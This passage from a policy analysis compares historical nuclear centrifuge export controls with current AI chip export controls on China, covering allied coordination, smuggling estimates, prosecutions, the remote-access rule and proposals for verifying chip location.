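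Good counts from that period are hard to find. MarketPublishers, which sells market research, attributes more than 90 per cent of the maraging steel market in recent years to nine companies in Japan, China, the United States, France, Austria and Brazil. The list is doubtful, since it omits Carpenter, the American steelmaker that Pervez approached. But it agrees with Milhollin's 2002 testimony that six countries had producers, so a refusal by one or two governments would not have been enough to cut off supply.

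Pakistan started buying centrifuge components in August 1975 from European companies that already supplied Urenco, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). A physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch company for inverters, and Khan knew many of the other Dutch suppliers from his job. Foreign governments knew about this buying by the late 1970s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In April 1979 the United States put pressure on Pakistan by cutting off economic and military aid, but the European suppliers were under the authority of other governments.

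Those governments had often left such sales legal. The NSG had existed since 1975, but most of its members did not control dual-use exports, as the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* explains. Many also supplied nuclear plants without requiring the buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear work. Argentina and Brazil exploited this by awarding lucrative contracts to the suppliers with the least demanding terms, so a government that insisted on stricter ones could expect to lose the business to another country.

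Money was the usual motive for the companies too. According to exportcontrols.info, a website about illicit nuclear trade, some of the firms that sold to Iraq were in financial trouble and welcomed large contracts. Managers were more willing to sell if they could believe, or at least claim, that the goods were for civilian industry. Penalties were light, and a company that depended on Iraqi orders was unlikely to ask many questions.

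Iraq's purchase of maraging steel shows that one country's refusal to export could achieve little. In 1988 a French dealer told an Iraqi centrifuge official that an export licence for the steel would be difficult to get. Iraq then bought the steel from the Austrian company Boehler through a middleman. Austrian law did not require a licence for the sale, so nobody faced prosecution. Boehler may not have known the steel was going to Iraq, since a former inspector said the company believed the middleman was buying for Pakistan.

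Governments could sometimes stop a particular order. American telegrams from 1985, published by the Wilson Center, show that the United States asked West Germany about uranium enrichment equipment bound for Pakistan. The Foreign Office in Bonn found that the equipment had not yet left and told the companies they needed a licence. This worked because American intelligence had learned of the order in time. By the autumn of 1986, Pakistani agents were looking for aluminium tubes in West Germany.

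### Iraq's programme and the 1992 list

The NSG had seven members when it began, according to *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a summary of a British government file. It stopped meeting after publishing its guidelines in 1978. Its members met again in The Hague in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, for the first time in twelve years. They set up a working group on dual-use exports, according to another British file, *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023).

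What international inspectors found in Iraq soon gave the working group a strong reason to finish. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers could refuse to sell Iraq a centrifuge but still sell it dual-use goods for building one, because the guidelines did not cover those goods. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, a large part of Iraq's effort had gone into buying such goods and using them to make items on the trigger list.

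The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced that 27 countries had adopted the dual-use list in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, after a year of negotiation. Austria was one of the 27. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W* (1992) records a British minister telling Parliament that the members intended to apply the list by the end of the year. The guidelines asked members to consult and exchange information, which makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to buy from another.

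The same countries already knew about Pakistan's purchases in 1980 and could have agreed on a list then. They did so only after the discovery of Iraq's programme, though the market for these goods had not suddenly become more concentrated.

The 27 governments named by the IAEA do not include several producing countries, namely China, South Korea, Brazil, India and Pakistan. South Korea joined the NSG in 1995, Brazil in 1996 and China in 2004, while India and Pakistan are still outside. China, which MarketPublishers now ranks as the second-largest supplier of maraging steel, stayed outside for 12 years after the list appeared, although it adopted its own licensing rules for nuclear dual-use goods in 1998.

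The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had 29 members by June 1993 and now has 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each new member leaves one fewer country where buyers can avoid the group's controls, but it also makes the control list harder to change, because the NSG decides by consensus.

### Who makes the inputs for AI chips

The supply of AI hardware is much more concentrated. The table gives the leading suppliers in 2026, with maraging steel for comparison.

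| Input | Leading suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design software | 3 (Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA) | United States, with a German parent for Siemens EDA |
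| AI accelerators | 2 main sellers (Nvidia, AMD), plus Google and Amazon, which design their own | United States |
| Maraging steel | At least 10 | Japan, China, United States, France, Austria, Brazil |

At some stages, buyers have fewer options than the number of suppliers listed. Three companies can make leading-edge chips, but Nvidia relies on TSMC for its best accelerators. Japan is not in the chip rows, but Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other equipment that chip factories need.

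A country that wants to make its own accelerators needs all of these stages except the last. If every supplier at one stage refuses to sell, the country must build that stage itself, even if suppliers at the other stages keep selling. Washington therefore needs agreement at only one stage. For EUV machines it needs the Dutch government, and for high-bandwidth memory it needs South Korea and the American company Micron.

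Chinese companies are working on every stage, and Huawei and Cambricon already sell accelerators. The table counts only the suppliers of the best products, so it is a good guide to who can withhold those products but understates how many companies can supply usable ones.

### Applying American law to foreign companies

The United States can get foreign chip companies to refuse sales in a way it never could with European steelmakers. It applies its own export rules to goods made abroad, on the grounds that they contain American parts or were made with American technology.

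For most goods going to China, a foreign-made product falls under American controls if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. If a Japanese company sold a $10 million machine containing $1 million of such parts, it would normally need no American licence, because the share is 10 per cent. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced this 25 per cent threshold to zero for certain advanced lithography equipment, so any controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under the controls.

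The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and can apply even to goods with no American parts. It is unusually powerful for chips because virtually no chip in the world can be made without some American tools or design software, as export control specialist Emily Kilcrease put it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, write that none of America's partners has a comparable rule.

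When Washington extended its export controls to foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not exports from South Korea or Taiwan. A government could therefore keep control over its own companies' exports by adopting rules that Washington found acceptable.

Foreign companies can also respond to export controls by avoiding American components. When the United States tightened its rules on satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the decline to foreign companies redesigning their satellites without American parts. Replacing American chip tools and design software would be harder, but each extension of the rules gives companies more reason to try.

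### What the allies did

The Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, months after the United States did so in October 2022. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress". When Washington later complained that ASML was filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

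Japan wrote its rules without naming China, to avoid offending a large trading partner, and resisted an American request to restrict chemicals. South Korean companies cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but as of 2025 their government had passed no matching export controls. The United States also gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China with restricted equipment. Taiwan went further in June 2025 and added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of buyers that need a licence.

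These governments do not all see China the same way. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its armed forces. South Korea and Taiwan fear being drawn into a war between China and the United States, while the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese military threat. All four have companies that would lose sales. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

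### From the H20 to the defence bill

Allies have also had to follow a changing American policy. By August 2025 the United States had reversed its new restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip and chip design software to China, reportedly in exchange for China relaxing its controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that trading away export controls compromises the aim of limiting an adversary's military power. It also makes it harder to ask the Dutch to give up sales for the sake of security.

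After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The case-by-case licensing rule followed in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government therefore had a financial interest in approving exports that it had earlier restricted on security grounds.

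Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left these sales out of its next forecast. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive the week before Kress's statement but was back in the job by the end of the month. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes calls from Republicans and Democrats for tighter limits after his return.

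Congress may now write stricter limits into law. In July 2026 legislators moved to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill. China condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The measures needed only his approval to be included in the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress still had to pass it.

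| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives partner countries 150 days to align their rules |

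The MATCH Act matters most for cooperation because it would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the ban, so the companies would instead need American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

### Whether to sell

Huang argues that controls push China to replace American chips sooner, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

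Lewis supports this view in *H200* with examples of earlier controls that backfired. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then built a successful drone industry. Restrictions on encryption, which lasted until 1999, helped foreign software companies gain on American ones. After the United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China, the European Union subsidised its own component makers.

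But other countries could already make many of these goods, or learn to do so fairly quickly. Encryption also fails the first condition for a chokepoint, because it is mostly knowledge. Lewis's examples would be a better guide to accelerators if China could readily make a close equivalent, which it cannot yet do but may in future.

The case against selling the chips to China is that they give Chinese developers computing power immediately, while any leverage from their dependence comes later and only if Washington is willing to use it. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that the government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Some supporters of controls also think AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, in which case even a short lead could be decisive.

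Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the total computing power available to Chinese companies under two policies and compares it with the computing power installed in the United States. One policy allows them to rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The other ends H200 sales and enforces strict controls on smuggling and remote access.

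| American lead in computing power, 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger lead in both columns. The benefit is much greater if Chinese factories struggle, since controls matter less once China can make plenty of its own chips. The policies differ in several ways, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of H200 sales.

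Huang's argument implies that strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly, while sales would keep its growth slow. If so, the American lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy, and selling would earn the United States revenue without reducing that lead. Strict controls would still give it a larger lead before then. Rhodium Group estimates that they would double the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12.

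The main question is therefore how much American policy affects China's efforts to make chips. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to continue pursuing self-reliance whichever policy Washington chooses, which weakens Huang's case. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, offers his case some support. It quotes an analyst who said that a prolonged halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. But another analyst in the article named advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, and extra demand for Chinese chips does not supply those machines.

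### CoCom and the strain of refusing together

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the longest test of whether allies can keep refusing to sell. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to deny the Soviet bloc militarily useful technology and disbanded it in 1994. It had 17 members by the end and was never based on a treaty.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that such coalitions weaken over time. Officials keep finding goods that could help an adversary, so the list of controlled goods grows. A longer list costs exporters more and is harder to enforce, which gives members more reason to seek exceptions.

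During the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union improved, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some ignored the rules. French companies sold the Soviets restricted milling machines. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had turned down similar Soviet requests, but it reconsidered when it learned of the French sales. It and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers.

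The United States also tried to force its allies to comply. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, it extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. The foreign direct product rule is stronger, because a chip company cannot easily do without American technology, but it can cause the same resentment.

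Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, concluding that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Even Lind and Mastanduno say it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a short list of militarily important goods. They cite Philip Hanson, a historian of Soviet trade, who judged that the embargo probably delayed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

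The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. A lead of 4–6 years would be very valuable in AI today. It is hard to say how much of the remaining lead was due to CoCom, because Soviet factories were also poor at using the technology they did obtain. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories and the state tourism agency all pursuing the same IBM computer. Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology.

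The two accounts also lead to different advice. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral institutions, because CoCom at least coordinated the main suppliers regularly. Lind and Mastanduno warn that a new CoCom would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China, and that some would decline to join. The evidence from the 1960s supports keeping the list of controlled goods short, whichever institution maintains it.

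### A buyer that can retaliate

Of the assumptions behind centrifuge controls, the one that applies least well to chips is that supplier countries lose little by refusing to sell. Pakistan and Iraq could be important customers for a struggling engineering company, but they bought too little to matter much to the economies of West Germany or the Netherlands. Pakistan's role in the Afghan war gave it some influence over Washington, which helped it keep its American aid after the Pervez case, but it had no comparable influence over the countries that made the steel and machines.

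China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Even the Soviet Union was a much smaller customer of the CoCom members, whose trade with the whole Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of their total. Giving up Chinese sales would therefore be a bigger sacrifice for SK Hynix or ASML than turning down a Pakistani order was for a European company in 1985.

China is also a rival producer. When a steelmaker refused Pakistan, it lost one order and did not have to worry about a Pakistani competitor. When Nvidia stops selling to China, some of its former customers will buy from Huawei or Cambricon, and the revenue helps those companies develop better chips. Restrictions on equipment likewise create customers for Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA.

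Finally, China can withhold things that its suppliers need. It produces most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has also warned South Korean companies not to send equipment containing its rare earths to American military contractors.

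In October 2025 China announced rules for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. The rules closely resembled the American rules on foreign products, and China suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce.

China's position depends on the same conditions as America's. Many of these minerals exist elsewhere, and other countries can build mines and refineries if they are willing to pay for them. But that takes years, and in the meantime a shortage could stop production in industries unrelated to AI. The H20 decision of August 2025 suggests the threat has already influenced American policy. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either selling or refusing to sell.

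## How much must get through, and whether anyone notices

Some goods get through even when every supplier government agrees to refuse sales. The fifth condition is therefore that the buyer needs so much of the input that its purchases would be noticed. How much it needs depends partly on whether production uses up the input.

### Inputs that run out and inputs that last

Maraging steel and carbon fibre are used up in making centrifuge rotors, so a smuggled batch makes only a limited number before the programme has to buy more. If officials stop nine out of ten steel shipments, they cut the programme's supply by nine-tenths. Stopping nine out of ten balancing machines may achieve very little, because a single machine can balance every rotor made in a workshop for years.

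Officials also get fewer chances to notice purchases of durable machines. A programme that uses up its steel has to keep ordering more, and any order could attract attention. A workshop may buy one balancing machine and not order another for many years.

| Input | Where it ends up | What one that gets through provides |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel or carbon fibre | In a centrifuge | A limited number of rotors |
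| Balancing machine | In the workshop | Help with years of production |
| High-bandwidth memory | In an accelerator | Part of one accelerator |
| AI accelerator | In a data centre | A tiny share of what a large developer needs |
| Lithography machine | In a chip factory | Help with years of production, if someone maintains it |

An accelerator also lasts for years, but a leading developer needs thousands of them and must regularly replace them to keep up with its rivals, so one smuggled accelerator hardly matters. A lithography machine is much more like a balancing machine. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chip factory lacks only one lithography machine, and that with it the factory could make 20,000 accelerators a year for ten years. Letting that machine through would matter as much as letting through 200,000 accelerators. Officials can therefore tolerate a few lost chips more easily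 than a few lost machines.

Lithography machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, and its maker's engineers install it. It then needs spare parts and specialist maintenance, which give the maker some influence after the sale. This is why there are controls on servicing. The governments behind the 1992 nuclear list saw a similar problem with parts. In the text that the IAEA circulated, they said that trade in component parts should not defeat the controls, but they had not yet agreed on a workable definition of a component part.

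### Balancing machines as trade goods

Balancing machines are bought by the makers of many products, such as turbochargers, pumps, fans and jet engines. Schenck, a company in Darmstadt, Germany, has made the machines for over a century and has competitors in countries including Italy, Japan, the United States and China.

The 1992 list puts "centrifugal multiplane balancing machines" under equipment for separating uranium isotopes, whereas maraging steel and strong fibres are in a general section on materials. The machines' placement suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of centrifuges, though the section titles don't affect what the entries cover.

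Attempts to buy balancing machines later contributed to an intelligence failure. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. Their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not convinced by the evidence. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

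The suspicion was reasonable, since Iraq had run a secret centrifuge programme before 1991. But all of these goods had other uses, and a country with any engineering industry might want several of them at once, so together they were weaker evidence than the agencies thought.

### Orders as a warning

Intelligence agencies pay attention to such orders because a small centrifuge plant is hard to see. It uses much less electricity than plants using older enrichment methods and can fit into an ordinary industrial building. Iran put one inside a mountain at Fordow, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it only in 2009. An order for parts may come years before the plant is built, and agencies can learn from it what kind of machine a programme is building and who buys for it.

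The steelmaker's report in the Pervez case was one such warning. Another came in the mid-1990s, when American intelligence learned that a Chinese state company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets to A. Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. In May 1996, under American pressure, China promised not to help nuclear facilities outside safeguards.

A suspicious order helps investigators only if the company that receives it tells someone. Albright and Stricker's *Man Charged with Exporting U.S. Goods to Pakistan’s Nuclear Program* describes the case against Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani living in Maryland. According to the indictment, Akhtar supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme with radiation detectors and other goods from 2005 to 2010. Several American companies asked who would use the goods or warned that a sale might need a licence. In April 2008 a Commerce Department agent asked Akhtar about one order.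 He gave a false answer, and the goods left the country the next month.

Albright and Stricker conclude that a smuggling network can operate for years before it makes a mistake serious enough to prompt an investigation. They wanted the American government to warn companies about suspicious traders, as Britain and Germany did. Without such warnings, each supplier knows only about the unusual enquiries it receives itself.

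### The disputed order for 100,000 magnets

In February 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that Iran had tried to buy 100,000 ring magnets from China about a year earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security inferred from the order that Iran meant to greatly increase its number of IR-1 centrifuges. It was unclear whether the purchase had succeeded.

Common Dreams (2013) set out the objections of Yousaf Butt, a physicist at a non-proliferation research centre. Such magnets are also used in loudspeakers, electric motors and medical scanners. The Institute had described their dimensions as "almost exactly" right for the centrifuge. But ceramic magnets are brittle and very hard to reshape, so Butt asked why someone buying 100,000 of them would not order exactly the right size.

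Butt also thought the enquiry was too open for a secret programme, since the writer introduced the buyer as "a great factory in south of Iran". The apparent supplier was a tiny firm in Chennai, India, whose owner said its magnets were for products such as loudspeakers and medical equipment.

The objections about size and other uses are the strongest. The openness of the enquiry is a weaker objection, because buyers for secret programmes can be careless, as Pervez was.

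The number of magnets proves little by itself, because a loudspeaker factory might have an ordinary use for 100,000 of them, even though a laboratory would not. By contrast, Iraq revealed its intentions by asking for far more spare switches than its kidney-stone machines needed. The earlier sale of magnets to Pakistan was much smaller than the disputed Iranian order, but there was little doubt about the magnets' purpose because the buyer was Khan's laboratory.

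Orders for AI chips are less useful as a warning because large data centres are easier to find than small centrifuge plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that their electricity use and heat can reveal them, although neither shows whether the computers are training an AI model or simulating the climate. Smaller projects are harder to spot. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

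### How many chips reach China

Researchers measure smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, because smugglers move several kinds of chip. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared from legal sales, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for allegations that might be wrong and chips that might not have arrived, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

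The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch AI assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators knew of 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

The other approach started with the sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, most handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gave a median of 700,000. For both calculations, Epoch AI drew thousands of random values for the uncertain numbers, and it then combined the results.

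It also compared its estimate with two earlier ones, by CNAS and by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two sets of allegations, about the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also account for roughly 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

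Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling, but none of it gives a reliable total. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though countries often record the same trade differently.

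Far less trade appears in documents that name particular chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, traced 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the records.

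### Whether that is a lot

Smuggled chips add substantially to China's legal supply. The documented cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal total of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is more than half that total, which would make smuggled chips about a third of China's overall supply. At the top of the range, they would make up more than half.

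Changes in what companies may legally sell can have effects of a similar size. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. If all of them were H200s, which have the same processing power as H100s, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Nvidia stopped shipping these chips in November 2026, so exports may never come close to that limit.

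Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3 per cent of global AI computing power, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. American companies have since added chips very quickly. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

A single training project needs much less. Epoch AI's median estimate would be enough for more than 300 clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3, which had 2,048 H800s. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, but one Chinese seller described a single order for 2,000. Smuggling on this scale cannot close China's gap with the United States in total computing power, but it can supply a capable developer with enough chips to train a good model.

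### Prosecutions

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions by the US Justice Department. Taiwan has also brought charges. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reported that the defendants there included a senior manager, in the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

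| Case | Goods | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, United States | About 1,800 H100s | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees, United States | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Indictment |
| Nvidia manager and eight others, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Charges in August 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Possibly 50,000 missing chips | Criminal investigation |

The Hao Global plea deal covers less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The Supermicro case could account for far more, but the indictment explicitly puts only $510 million worth of the servers in China.

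The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives the official account. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

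In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Reagan administration had also been reluctant to punish Pakistan after the Pervez case. In both cases officials had evidence but also a diplomatic reason to wait.

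The case also led to changes at Nvidia. Jensen Huang briefly resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company's trade compliance team would answer to a new committee.

### Using a chip without importing it

A country can pay Urenco to enrich uranium, but it still has to bring the enriched uranium home, where safeguards apply. A company that rents accelerators abroad can send its data and receive the finished model over a network. Nothing on an export control list has to enter its country, a problem that never arose with centrifuge controls.

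Developers can also carry their data to chips abroad. Fortune (2025) repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

Renting chips in this way was generally legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The agency confirmed this in 2014. The smuggling estimates therefore leave out rented chips.

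Chinese companies may have rented a great deal of computing power. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals in 2024 and 2025. A Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba appears often in the records, with agreements for computing capacity through 2028. The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not show how much computing power Alibaba received.

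The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule applies when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or certain other countries, which according to Morrison Foerster means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, that is

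12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

DeepSeek's V3 cluster had a total TPP of about 32.4 million, well above the threshold. A company could still rent several hundred H100s for smaller projects.

Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. According to Tang, the rule describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

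Experts told AFP that tighter American restrictions were reducing Chinese laboratories' access to chips in the short term (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). The longer-term effect will depend on whether officials can tell who is using a data centre. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long.

Software can also help recognise training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a system that used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers trying to disguise their work. A cloud company also cannot see what its customer rents elsewhere.

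### Checking where a chip is

The most developed proposal for tracking chips after a sale would measure how quickly they respond to a message. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. Suppose that a server in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network delays could also cause it.

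Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that this method could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles and that the most advanced chips already have the functions it needs. An owner could disconnect a chip, but the missing replies would give officials a reason to investigate. Faking locations on a large scale would be very difficult. Even so, Burga would not rely on such features for chips sold to China, because a determined government might defeat them.

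Burga proposed an incentive to adopt security features. At the time, companies in some countries could buy up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The proposal would have cut this limit to 200 unless the chips had approved security features. It relied on the AI Diffusion framework, which is now largely defunct, but the Chip Security Act could introduce location tracking another way.

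Location checks would help most against the kind of diversion that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. They would not help against remote access, because someone abroad can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. A meter built into the chip could record how much work the chip does, which would help detect large training projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

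## How long controls delay a determined buyer

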